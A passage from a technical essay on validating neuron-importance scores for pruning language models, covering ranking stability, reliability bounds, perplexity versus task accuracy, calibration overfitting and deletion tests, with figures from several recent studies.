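| Integrated gradients | .965 | .756 | 57,000 | .970 | .773 |
| Consensus-2 | .945 | .727 | 65,000 | .950 | .750 |
| LRP | .913 | .635 | 92,000 | .923 | .646 |

Even with a correlation of 0.913, over a fifth of the LRP mask (92,000 rows) depends on the sample, because many rows score so close to the cut-off that a small change in score moves them in or out. Stability reports for pruning should therefore give the overlap at the intended pruning rate as well as the correlation.

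The engineer would choose Wanda by these figures, but removing the 30% of rows that Wanda or mean activation ranks lowest destroys the model's ability to predict text. Removing the 30% ranked lowest by any of the three attribution scores at the bottom of the table does far less damage. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, mean activation and integrated gradients have similar mask overlaps (0.877 and 0.849), but the damage from their masks differs by a factor of nearly 300.

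The paper's introduction overstates the finding when it says that the most stable selector is the least faithful and even reduces refusal. The selector that reduced refusal was mean activation, but Wanda was more stable in the paper's results and was not part of the refusal experiment. Results from five selectors in two broad families show that a very stable selector can be very bad, but they can't establish that stability and validity generally move in opposite directions.

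### Why some scores hardly move

The row-summed Wanda score is only slightly more sensitive to the calibration text than a score computed from weights alone, because the text affects it only through the typical size of each input. Eight passages of 128 tokens provide about 1,000 tokens for estimating these sizes. For most layers in this model, the score sums over 4,096 inputs, so many of the estimation errors average out. If each input size were wrong by 10% and the errors were independent, a sum of 4,096 similar terms would be wrong by about 0.16%. An error that changes all of a layer's input sizes by the same factor rescales the layer's scores without changing their order.

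Mean absolute activation also averages a quantity that is never negative. Suppose the absolute value of a row's output averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 1 across tokens. With 1,000 independent tokens, the estimated average is off by about 3%. Gradients and relevance can have either sign, so positive and negative contributions may nearly cancel. If their average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is still 1, the error with 1,000 tokens is about 63%. This is probably part of why attribution scores need more text, though the exact effect depends on when an implementation takes absolute values.

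The comparison with C4 supports the same explanation. Eswar and colleagues attribute the stability of Wanda and mean activation to weight statistics and overall activation sizes, which hardly differ between Wikipedia and web text. These scores are stable because they don't track how a row's output affects the prediction at each token, the effect most likely to vary with the text.

### A fixed part and some noise

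Let $S_i^{(A)}$ and $S_i^{(B)}$ be the scores of component $i$ on two separate samples. Each is the sum of a fixed part, which is the score's average over all the text that could have been sampled, and an error from the particular sample:

$$S_i^{(A)} = f_i + e_i^{(A)},\qquad S_i^{(B)} = f_i + e_i^{(B)}.$$

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the fixed part, and have the same variance in both samples, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

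$$\mathrm{corr}\left(S^{(A)},S^{(B)}\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

This expression does not include $\Delta_i$, the effect of removing the component. The correlation is high whenever the differences in $f_i$ between components are much larger than the sampling error, whatever $f_i$ measures. The sampling variance of an average over $n$ independent passages is proportional to $1/n$, so any averaged score that varies between components can become almost perfectly stable with enough calibration data.

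Reversing both rankings leaves their Spearman correlation unchanged, even though the rows that were safest to remove are now marked as the most important. No stability threshold can therefore distinguish a perfect ranking from its reverse.

A network with four hidden units shows how an ordinary importance score could rank units in reverse. The output is the sum of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight, so removing a unit subtracts that product from the output.

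| Unit | Average activation | Outgoing weight | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose each activation varies independently from text to text, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5. Units C and D, whose average activations differ by 2, are the most likely to swap places. The difference between their activations has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so they swap on only about 2 texts in 1,000. Two single texts give the same ranking about 99.5% of the time, and with samples of eight texts, swaps almost never happen. The activation ranking is therefore almost perfectly stable, even though its correlation with the true effects is −1.

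Pruning the two units with the lowest activations removes C and D and lowers the output from 6.9 to 0.4. Pruning A and B instead would lower it only to 6.5. Measuring activations on more text would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong order, because the information she lacks is in the outgoing weights. Gradient times activation would be exact here, since the output is linear in the activations. The numbers are extreme, but the kind of rescaling described earlier for the LLaMA MLP can create such differences without changing the network's output.

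### How much stability a valid score needs

Noise does limit how good a score can be. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, calls the correlation between two equivalent measurements the reliability, $R$. In the model above, $R$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the fixed part. The correlation between the score and the true effects is then

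$$\mathrm{corr}(S,\Delta) = \sqrt{R}\cdot\mathrm{corr}(f,\Delta) \le \sqrt{R}.$$

A score with a reliability of 0.25 can't have a correlation above 0.5 with the effects, even if its fixed part tracks them perfectly. The limit rises to 0.95 at a reliability of 0.9 and falls to zero at a reliability of zero. High reliability is therefore necessary for a strong correlation with the effects, but it doesn't guarantee one.

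The limit relies on several assumptions. The errors must be unrelated to the true effects, which fails if the engineer computes the score and measures the damage on the same passages. Chance features of that text would then affect both, and the correlation could exceed the limit. The two samples must also be separate, equally large and drawn from the same source. The formula uses Pearson's correlation, so it is only approximate for ranks. Noise in the measured effects lowers the observed correlation further.

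Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a valid score. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but it is unnecessary only in the sense that a useful score need not be the most stable one available. A valid score still needs some stability, and all five selectors in the experiment were quite stable. Even LRP had a correlation of 0.913 between 8 and 128 passages. The experiment didn't test a selector with a correlation of 0.3, whose low stability would considerably limit its validity.

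Their figures also give a rough estimate of the limit for LRP. If every passage is equally noisy, and allowing for the nested samples, the correlation of 0.913 between scores from 8 and 128 passages implies that scores from 16, 32 and 64 passages should correlate with the 128-passage scores at 0.956, 0.981 and 0.993. The reported values are 0.953, 0.972 and 0.990, so this simple model fits fairly well. Under it, the reliability of the LRP score is about 0.82 with 8 passages and 0.98 to 0.99 with 128, which limits validity to about 0.91 and 0.99 respectively. Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem for LRP at the sample size that Eswar and colleagues use, and the differences in stability between the five selectors are almost no help in judging which could be valid.

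The limit applies to a correlation over all components, and noise may affect the damage a mask does much less. LRP's masks from 8 and 128 passages differ by 92,000 rows, but the mask from 8 passages does only somewhat more damage. This may be because many rows near the cut-off have similar effects, or because the network has many sets of rows that are about equally safe to remove.

### When different scores agree

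Agreement between two different scores also doesn't confirm that either one measures importance. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between the row-summed Wanda score and mean activation. Both scores use the same weights and inputs, and they differ mainly in whether contributions of opposite sign can cancel. If a shared component makes up 88% of the variance of each score and the rest is unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.88 even if that component has nothing to do with importance. Both scores also ignore later layers, so they can be wrong in the same way.

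Agreement among the attribution scores needs the same caution. LRP and integrated gradients correlate at 0.65 on this model, but both trace the same next-token loss back through the same network on the same passages. Each also correlates at 0.91 with Consensus-2, but that is not evidence, because Consensus-2 is the average of their ranks.

Strong disagreement is more informative. Wanda and integrated gradients correlate at −0.58, and LRP and Wanda at −0.43. Correlations among three rankings constrain each other. If two rankings correlate at $r$, they can't both correlate with a third at more than

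$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

For $r=-0.58$ this bound is 0.46. Wanda and integrated gradients both have a rank stability of 0.96 or higher, but at least one of them must correlate with the true effects at 0.46 or less. Finding out which one requires measuring the effects.

Eswar and colleagues say the two families rank rows in roughly opposite orders. This description fits LLaMA-3.1-8B better than Qwen3-8B, where correlations between the families range from −0.43 to 0.04. Layer depth may explain part of the pattern. The attribution scores are higher in early and middle layers, while magnitude and Wanda scores rise towards the end of the network. Rankings pooled across layers could therefore be negatively correlated even if the two families agreed fairly well within each layer.

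### Changing the corpus

Drawing a second sample from the same corpus can make a ranking look more settled than it is. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, measured how far the hidden units of the MLP move when the calibration text changes. For a layer with $N$ units and corpora $A$ and $B$, they define the rank drift of unit $i$ as

$$d_i = \frac{|r_A(i)-r_B(i)|}{N-1},$$

where $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are its ranks within the layer. A drift of 0 means that the unit keeps its place, and a drift of 1 means that it moves from one end of the ranking to the other. When they resampled one corpus, the median rank correlation was 0.98. When they switched between WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, it fell to 0.62. The drop was uneven, with some units moving a long way and others hardly at all.

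The apparent fixed part on one corpus includes a part specific to that corpus, which resampling the corpus counts as signal. The C4 comparison on LLaMA-3.1-8B suggests the same for LRP. If the noise estimate above is right, two separate samples of 128 Wikipedia passages should give a correlation of about 0.98. Wikipedia and C4 gave 0.923, so most of that drop must come from the difference between the corpora.

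A ranking that changes with the corpus may still be valid, because the effect of removing a part can depend on the input, and a valid score should reflect that. Averaging over corpora should make a ranking less dependent on any one of them, but it may not produce a better mask. Liu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, keeping half of the prunable structure. Their baseline scored units on WikiText-2 alone. They then combined WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank in three ways (averaging scores, averaging ranks and pooling the text). Average accuracy on seven commonsense benchmarks fell from 45.7% to between 42.0% and 42.8%, although all three combinations improved perplexity on the Penn Treebank.

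Their own method uses repeatability in a more limited way. It groups similar units and finds low-scoring groups whose internal ranking changes a lot between the corpora. For each one, it draws independent subsets of both corpora and uses the scores from the corpus whose ranking repeats better across its subsets. In their ablation study, adding this step raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 46.4% and lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 147 to 125. This is reasonable evidence that repeatability can help choose between two sources of data for the same score. But the paper doesn't compare this with choosing a corpus at random, so some of the gain may come from using the second corpus for these groups.

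### Stability offered as validation

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a larger claim for a stable ranking in *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*. They prune networks used in chemistry and materials science to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They score each block of features by the first-order estimate of how much the predicted energy would change without it. In one experiment, they cut a model from 256 channels to 128, retrained it and scored the remaining channels again. The Spearman correlation between the scores before and after retraining was 0.81, and 14 of the 16 highest-ranked channels stayed in the top 16. The paper presents this as validating the reliability of the pruning criterion.

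The overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 16 from 128 channels would share about two. It measures whether retraining reshuffles the scores of the surviving channels, but it can't show whether the criterion was right to discard the other 128. Retraining also starts from the weights of the chosen channels, and the same formula scores the network afterwards, so a criterion that systematically undervalued certain channels could easily pass this test.

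In a better test from the same paper, Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring blocks from one layer without retraining, then compared the predicted change in energy with the actual change on 500 atomic configurations. The correlation was 0.997 with 25% of the channels removed, 0.972 with 50% and 0.876 with 75%. At 75%, the estimate was also too small, with an average predicted change of 37.5 meV per atom and a measured change of 46.6. Because this test changes the network itself, it can reveal an error in the estimate that rescoring would miss. It is limited, though, because they used the same 500 configurations to score the blocks, choose which to remove and test the predictions, and because each correlation is across configurations for one mask rather than across different channels.

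They also compared criteria after a short retraining. Choosing channels by magnitude, which needs no data and so gives the same ranking for any sample, led to an energy error of 47.7 meV per atom. Choosing them at random gave 42.7, and the gradient-based criterion gave 35.9. The difference between magnitude and random choice may not be reliable, since their force errors were nearly equal, but magnitude clearly gained no advantage from its perfectly stable ranking.

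Some methods build stability into the score itself. In *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recompute their scores several times during fine-tuning and treat units whose ranks vary more as less important. They reason that randomness mainly affects the ranks of less significant units. But ranks also vary more where many units have nearly equal scores, so the variation partly reflects how closely the scores are spaced. The rule would also protect a useless unit with a steady score and penalise a useful one whose contribution depends on the input. The printed formula is also wrong, because it averages each rank's signed deviation from the mean rank, and that average is always zero. The method presumably uses absolute or squared deviations.

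### What repeated scoring is good for

An engineer can use repeated scoring to choose how much calibration text to collect, increasing the sample until two separate samples give nearly the same mask. The figures for LRP suggest that 128 passages are too few on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The masks from 64 and 128 passages overlap at 0.856, so about 32,000 rows still change places even though half of the text is the same. More text would make the mask more reproducible, but it might not make it safer, because these two masks do about the same damage.

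Reproducibility matters when other people need to check or reuse a mask. If one team publishes a list of pruned rows and a second team can't recover most of it from a fresh sample, the second team can't tell whether its code is wrong or the ranking is noisy. If the first team also reports the overlap expected between fresh samples, the second team can compare its own overlap with that figure. Changing only the seed can also reveal unintended randomness, for instance in a score that is supposed to be deterministic.

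A low correlation is a reason to look for the cause before running deletion tests. If the correlation rises with more text, sampling noise was the problem. If it stays low within one corpus, the scores may be almost tied, or the computation may be unstable, as happens in LRP when a denominator is close to zero. If it is high within each corpus but low between them, the engineer has to decide which kind of text the pruned model will process and calibrate on that.

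## What perplexity and calibration accuracy can and cannot show

After checking how closely her ranking repeats, the engineer would usually prune the model and measure its perplexity. Eswar and colleagues warn that perplexity, rank correlation and accuracy on calibration data cannot detect a bad selector, yet their main evidence against the activation-based selectors consists of perplexities. These positions are compatible because measuring how perplexity responds to a controlled deletion tests the selector, while measuring only the finished model's perplexity does not.

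### A grade and a comparison

The perplexity of a pruned model depends on the original model, the number of rows removed, the choice of rows and any later training. Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 16.5 and the pruned version has 18. The selector may have found rows that the model could spare, the pruning may have been so light that any rows would have done, or later training may have repaired the damage. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison arm, which is a second model that differs only in which rows are missing.

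A controlled deletion supplies the second model. The engineer zeroes mask $A$ in one copy of the network and mask $B$, of the same size, in another, and retrains neither. The difference

$$\text{PPL}(A)-\text{PPL}(B),\qquad |A|=|B|,$$

can then come only from the choice of rows, including how that choice spreads them over the layers. Eswar and colleagues use perplexity in this way when they compare deleting the lowest-ranked rows with deleting the highest-ranked ones.

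If perplexity reaches 100,000 straight after pruning, the mask was harmful, although the engineer can't tell from this whether a better mask exists at the same pruning rate. A passing result is less reliable as evidence that the model still works, especially when the limit is loose. In the refusal experiment, for example, edits that left the model unable to solve school mathematics problems still met a perplexity limit of 100.

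### Retraining repairs the damage

Many pruned models are trained further before use, and enough retraining can hide the severe damage done by a bad pruning mask. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the architecture of LLaMA-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. One of their methods, Minitron-width, keeps the channels with the largest activations. The model it produced had a perplexity on WikiText-2 of 36,761 immediately after pruning and 9.01 after retraining, about the same as the unpruned parent's 9.0.

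They also trained a network of the same reduced shape from random weights. Its perplexity was 11.17 when trained on the 50 billion retraining tokens alone and 8.69 when trained on all 250 billion. The pruned weights were therefore a better start than random ones, even though the pruned model could barely predict text. But a final perplexity of about 9 is no evidence for the selector, since a network trained from random weights can also reach it.

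Across eight pruned versions of the parent model, perplexity on WikiText-2 ranged from 11.9 to 36,761 before retraining and from 7.97 to 9.41 afterwards. Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity straight after pruning poorly predicts final quality. This is right about the size of the perplexity, but the ranking of the versions partly survived retraining, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.67 between the two sets of figures. Some of this agreement may come from the kind of pruning rather than the selectors, because methods that remove single weights tended to do well both before and after retraining.

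Repair doesn't always take billions of tokens. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed two weights from every group of four, choosing them by magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT. They then trained one transformer block at a time to reproduce the outputs of the same block in the intact model, using 256 text samples, or about a million tokens for most models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

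| Model | Criterion | Perplexity before repair | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Magnitude | 21,018 | 31.4 | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| | Wanda | 65.9 | 20.5 | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| | SparseGPT | 28.2 | 19.5 | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | Magnitude | 5,975 | 10.2 | 41.2% | 61.5% |
| | Wanda | 16.0 | 9.6 | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| | SparseGPT | 13.0 | 9.7 | 60.8% | 61.6% |

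The repair removed almost all of the difference between the criteria in the larger model, but magnitude still did clearly worse in the smaller one. Wagner and colleagues find that the gaps generally shrink as models grow, so an evaluation after repair is least informative about the selection criterion in large models.

This comparison has no random mask, so it does not show how well repair works after an arbitrary choice of weights. The design also limits how badly any of the three criteria could perform, because removing two weights from every group of four spreads the damage evenly, unlike removing rows by a global ranking.

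Brief retraining can also leave most of the damage in place. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed whole heads and MLP units from LLaMA models and retrained them on 1.5 million tokens per dataset, about 33,000 times fewer than Xu and colleagues used. Retraining on general instructions raised the average score across all tasks by only about one percentage point. Wagner and colleagues recovered much more performance with a similar amount of text. This may be because matching every block's output gives more guidance than matching a teacher's predictions, or because removing scattered weights does less damage than removing whole units.

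Relative measures can exaggerate how much a pruned model recovers after fine-tuning. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) divides the gain in accuracy by the accuracy before fine-tuning, and finds the largest relative gains in heavily pruned models. This is partly because dividing by a lower starting accuracy produces a larger relative gain. A model that climbs from 10% to 20% has a relative gain of 100%, while one that climbs from 80% to 84% has a relative gain of only 5% but remains far more useful.

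Someone who plans to retrain on 50 billion tokens may reasonably care little about the selector. But giving the importance score credit for the result requires the perplexity from before retraining and a comparison mask.

### Light pruning is an easy test

A pruned model can also score well because the original network is redundant. If a network has many parts it can spare, most small masks will do little harm, so we can't tell from a modest rise in perplexity whether the selector is good or mediocre.

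Published comparisons at different pruning rates give some support for this. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (Yu, An and colleagues) reports results for FLAP and OBC, two methods that score structures on a small sample and then adjust the remaining weights by formula, without retraining. In LLaMA-2-7B, FLAP's perplexity was 14% higher than OBC's with 20% removed (7.16 against 6.30) and 26% higher with 40% removed (11.49 against 9.13).

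In LLaMA-2-13B, OBC did better than the other method at 20% removal, with a perplexity of 5.53 against 6.31, but worse at 40%, with 11.67 against 9.07. An engineer who chose between them based on perplexity at 20% would have picked the worse method for 40% removal.

Both of these methods score the parts they remove, so the figures don't show that a random mask would pass at 20%. Work on pruning whole experts gives better evidence of redundancy, because quite different criteria can be nearly interchangeable there. But in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, activation-based selection kept higher accuracy than random removal in every model and at every pruning level studied. Engineers therefore have to check in each case whether a random mask would pass, by running one at the pruning rate they intend to use.

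### An average over tokens hides a rare behaviour

A controlled deletion fixes the missing comparison, but it still measures only what perplexity measures. Because perplexity depends on the average loss, a behaviour that affects few tokens hardly counts. If the loss rises by $\delta$ on a share $f$ of the tokens and stays the same on the rest, then

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{after}} = \text{PPL}_{\text{before}}\cdot e^{f\delta}.$$

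Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some behaviour, and pruning lowers the probability of the correct token in those cases from 0.9 to about 0.006. The loss on those tokens rises by 5, so perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{0.005}$, from 16.5 to 16.58. Most people would call the pruning lossless, even though the model has lost the behaviour. A mask that raises the loss on every token by a barely noticeable 0.1 looks much worse, because it raises perplexity by over 10%.

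For some behaviours $f$ is close to zero because the test text does not call for them. Encyclopaedia articles, for example, rarely tell the reader to answer in exactly three bullet points. Salim and colleagues pruned the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B at rates from 10% to 70% and found that instruction following failed first. At 30% removal, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer, had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to produce output in a required data format. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, keeping over half of their original accuracy at 50% removal, and language modelling declined last.

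They argue that much of the apparent loss of knowledge is a failure to answer in the expected form, or at all. If so, low benchmark accuracy can also mislead, by making a formatting problem look like missing knowledge. The order in which the abilities fail is less certain than the IFEval result, because each configuration was run only once and there is no obvious way to convert between accuracy and perplexity.

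Even in a like-for-like comparison, the pruning criterion with the best perplexity can have the worst benchmark accuracy. When Wagner and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-13B, before repairing it, magnitude gave the lowest perplexity of the three criteria, 7.37 against 7.62 for SparseGPT, but also the lowest benchmark accuracy, 49.9% against 55.9%. Perplexity does compare the criteria here, but only on how well each mask preserves the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text.

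### Perplexity and a known circuit in GPT-2

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines indirect object identification, a behaviour narrow enough that researchers have traced it inside the network. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher score than the repeated one, so guessing would be right half the time.

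Earlier work on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, had identified 26 attention heads that carry out the task. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a group called Name Movers copies the remaining name to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed heads or MLP neurons (hidden units, with their incoming and outgoing weights), choosing them by magnitude or at random. They then measured perplexity, without retraining, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table shows results for the models with 30% of the heads or neurons removed.

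| What they removed | Perplexity | Correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 23.4 | 51.4% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| Neurons, at random | 102.1 | 35.6% |
| Heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |

The paper emphasises the contrast between removing neurons by magnitude and removing heads at random. The model with neurons removed looks much less damaged by perplexity (74.6 against 140.1), but it gets the name right about half as often (17.7% against 36.4%). Its accuracy is well below chance, which means it consistently picks the wrong name rather than just having lost the ability to do the task. All 26 heads in the circuit are still in place, so a check that the circuit survived would pass, but the Name Movers now attend mainly to the repeated name and push the output towards it.

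Perplexity is still useful for detecting damage. It rose in every pruned model, and a value of 74.6, more than six times the baseline, clearly shows that the model is not intact. But ranking the models by perplexity put some of them in the wrong order. Across all twelve pruned models in the study, including those with 50% and 70% removed, the Spearman correlation between better perplexity and higher accuracy is only about 0.06.

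Accuracy on a single task is no better as a measure of general damage. When neurons are removed by magnitude, accuracy rises from 17.7% to 42.2% as the share removed grows from 30% to 70%, even though perplexity climbs to nearly 19,000. The heavily pruned model no longer distinguishes the names, so its accuracy rises towards chance.

For judging a selector, the two rows with neurons removed are more useful than the headline contrast, because heads and neurons are different components. Removing neurons by magnitude gives better perplexity than removing them at random, but does worse on the names task. The same two models show the same reversal on a second task, completing a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Accuracy on that task was 0.2% after removal by magnitude, compared with 33.8% after random removal. So whether magnitude is better than random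 selection as a score for neurons depends on the behaviour being tested.

Even the comparison between random and magnitude removal has weaknesses. Random removal took 30% of the neurons from each layer, while magnitude removal ranked all the neurons together, so the masks differ in how many neurons they remove from each layer as well as in which ones. The study used one random seed, and another might have produced random masks that did better or worse. With 300 test sentences, sampling error in the accuracies is only two to three percentage points, too small to explain the gap. Larger models may also have more alternative pathways than GPT-2 small to compensate for removed neurons.

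The paper's magnitude pruning method removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, so the paper is wrong to attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, which supposedly hold information about names and positions. The measured change in the Name Movers doesn't depend on this explanation, but it is still unclear why losing low-magnitude neurons misdirects them.

### Models that can choose an answer but not write one

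The form of the test also matters. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared tasks in which the model picks an option with tasks in which it writes an answer.

| | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tasks, average | 69.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% |
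| Five generation tasks, average | 22.3% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| GSM8K alone | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

The model without eight attention layers does about as well as the intact model on the multiple-choice average. The model without eight MLP layers loses five percentage points on that average and almost all of its generation score. Guessing inflates the multiple-choice scores, since it would get about 40% on these tasks and nothing on generation. After subtracting that 40% from the multiple-choice averages, the model without the MLP layers still keeps about 83% of the intact model's multiple-choice score, but under 4% of its generation score. GSM8K is the clearest single example of the loss in generation, because the intact model was already weak on the two programming tasks. Retrieval, where the model only has to place related texts close together, also held up fairly well, with the pruned models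 averaging 53.4 and 56.8 against 58.9 for the intact model.

He and colleagues trace part of the difference to the last step of the computation. The network turns its final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then exponentiates the logits to get probabilities. Raising one logit by 2 multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4 but barely changes the direction of a logit vector with tens of thousands of entries. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version, the vectors and logits stayed close to the originals while the probabilities moved much further. The answer to a multiple-choice question depends only on how the model ranks a few options at one step, and small shifts often don't change that ranking.

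During generation, the model also takes each output back in as input. If a pruned model has a 2% chance per token of making an error that ruins the answer, it completes a 100-token answer without one only 13% of the time. This part of the account is plausible, but the layer-by-layer measurements don't test it, because they use the intact model's text as the preceding text throughout.

Perplexity falls between the two kinds of task. It is calculated from the model's probabilities, so it reflects the amplified shifts. But each prediction starts from the true preceding text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the pruned model will be used to write answers, the engineer has to test it by having it generate some.

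### Accuracy on calibration data

Since perplexity can miss the behaviour she cares about, the engineer may prefer to measure it directly. Calibration accuracy is the share of the calibration prompts on which the pruned or edited model does what she wanted. (Calibration of confidence, which concerns whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, is a different property and doesn't test a selector either.)

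Problems arise when researchers use the same prompts to score components, choose how many to remove and judge the result. Components that happen to matter on those prompts get higher scores, and the chosen pruning rate may suit only those prompts. Yu and colleagues blame small calibration sets for scoring errors in which a method underrates neurons that matter on other inputs and removes them.

Reporting only the best-scoring setting tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose 36 settings all have a true success rate of 80%, and the engineer reports the best result. With 64 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of 36 independent results would exceed the true rate by about 11 points on average. With 500 prompts, the excess would be about 4 points.

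These numbers match the design of the refusal experiment. Eswar and colleagues scored rows on 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, tried 36 combinations of mask size and one other setting, and measured refusal on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from a separate split. They report the combination with the highest refusal rate among those that met their limits on perplexity and on refusing harmless prompts. Although they used separate prompts for scoring and evaluation, choosing the best of up to 36 combinations still inflates the reported rates. The excess is probably below 4 points, since the settings share prompts and many had different true rates. That is small compared with the changes they report, but testing the chosen combination on a third, new set of prompts would have removed it.

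Held-out prompts reveal when a model fits only its calibration sample, but prompts from the same collection as the sample share its patterns. In the refusal experiment, models with the chosen edits for hate and crime refused at most 8% of the held-out harmless prompts from the original collection. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the edits raised refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

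Perplexity has the same limitation when the test passages come from the calibration corpus. Yu and colleagues calibrated on the training split of WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on its test split. With 30% of LLaMA-2-70B removed, OBC had slightly better perplexity than their variant of it (4.40 against 4.46) but lower average accuracy on seven other tasks (67.9% against 71.3%).

Calibrating on the target task is acceptable in itself. Salim and colleagues found that calibrating on mathematics problems, alone or mixed with general text, worked best for pruning a model meant for mathematics. They computed importance scores on the training problems and tested the pruned model on different ones.

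Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the test measures the wording of a refusal instead of whether the model refused. The score in the refusal experiment compares the model's preference for openings such as "I must decline" with its preference for ones such as "Sure". The classifier that judges the replies is also sensitive to the wording of refusals. A model that apologized and then gave the harmful answer might therefore count as refusing on both measures. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that success on 45 unfamiliar categories of harm makes mimicry unlikely. That success is good evidence that the edit isn't tied to the original topics. But if the same classifier judges the new replies, an apology followed by a harmful answer could pass on any topic, so a judge that assesses the whole reply would be a better check.

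Even with fresh prompts and a careful judge, accuracy alone measures only how well one pruned model performs. To test the selector, the engineer also has to run the same prompts on a copy pruned with a layer-matched random mask.

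## Deleting the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked parts

A deletion test compares the harm from removing a network's lowest-ranked parts with the harm from removing the same number of its highest-ranked parts. If the score is valid, the first should be small and the second large. For the engineer with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the test has four steps.

1. Score every row on the calibration text and sort the rows by score.
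2. Zero the lowest-ranked $k$% of the rows, without retraining, and measure perplexity on text that played no part in the scoring. Call the result $L$.
3. Restore the original weights, zero the highest-ranked $k$% and measure perplexity on the same text. Call the result $M$.
4. Restore the weights again and repeat with other values of $k$ and with random rankings.

Step 2 is least-relevant-first deletion, and step 3 is most-relevant-first deletion. The test would show that activations rank the units of the four-unit network described earlier in exactly the wrong order, because removing the two lowest-ranked units does far more damage than removing the two highest-ranked ones.

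### From pixels to rows

The test comes from research on image classifiers. A heatmap scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. Researchers had several ways to compute heatmaps but no objective way to compare them. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed destroying the image piece by piece, starting with the highest-ranked part. They replaced one 9-by-9-pixel square at a time with random colours, recorded the classifier's score for its original answer after each replacement, and stopped after 100 squares (15.7% of the image). A better heatmap should make the score fall faster.

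They averaged the fall over 5,040 images from each of three data sets and compared it with the fall from a random order of squares. LRP did best on all three. On one data set, heatmaps made from plain gradients did worse than the random order.

In an appendix, they add the reverse order, which starts with the least relevant squares, and measure the area between the two curves. If $f_{\text{low}}(k)$ and $f_{\text{high}}(k)$ are the classifier's average scores after $k$ squares have gone from the bottom or the top of the ranking, the area is

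$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\big[f_{\text{low}}(k)-f_{\text{high}}(k)\big].$$

Eswar and colleagues apply the same idea to neuron rows. They have to use a single ranking for every input, because the rows belong to the network and not to one image. They also measure perplexity, which can rise almost without limit, so subtracting one result from the other causes problems.

Later studies often test only the top of a ranking. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) defines two orders, most relevant pixels first and least relevant pixels first, but uses only the former. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes growing sets of attention heads from the top of five rankings and compares the damage with that from five random orders. This is a reasonable way to test whether the top-ranked heads matter, but pruning depends on the bottom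 of the ranking.

### An audit of five language models

Eswar and colleagues ran both deletions on five base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Three are LLaMA models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the others are Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They compared seven selectors: LRP, integrated gradients (IG), the average of those two (Consensus-2), mean absolute activation, the row-summed Wanda score, weight magnitude and random choice.

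They zeroed the chosen share of each global ranking in one step and measured perplexity on 256 test passages from WikiText-2 at 18 removal rates from 5% to 90%. At nine of those rates, they also measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

The study is a preprint from Lexsi Labs, whose researchers have also published an attribution method that is not among the seven. Random choice ran with three seeds, and every other selector ran once.

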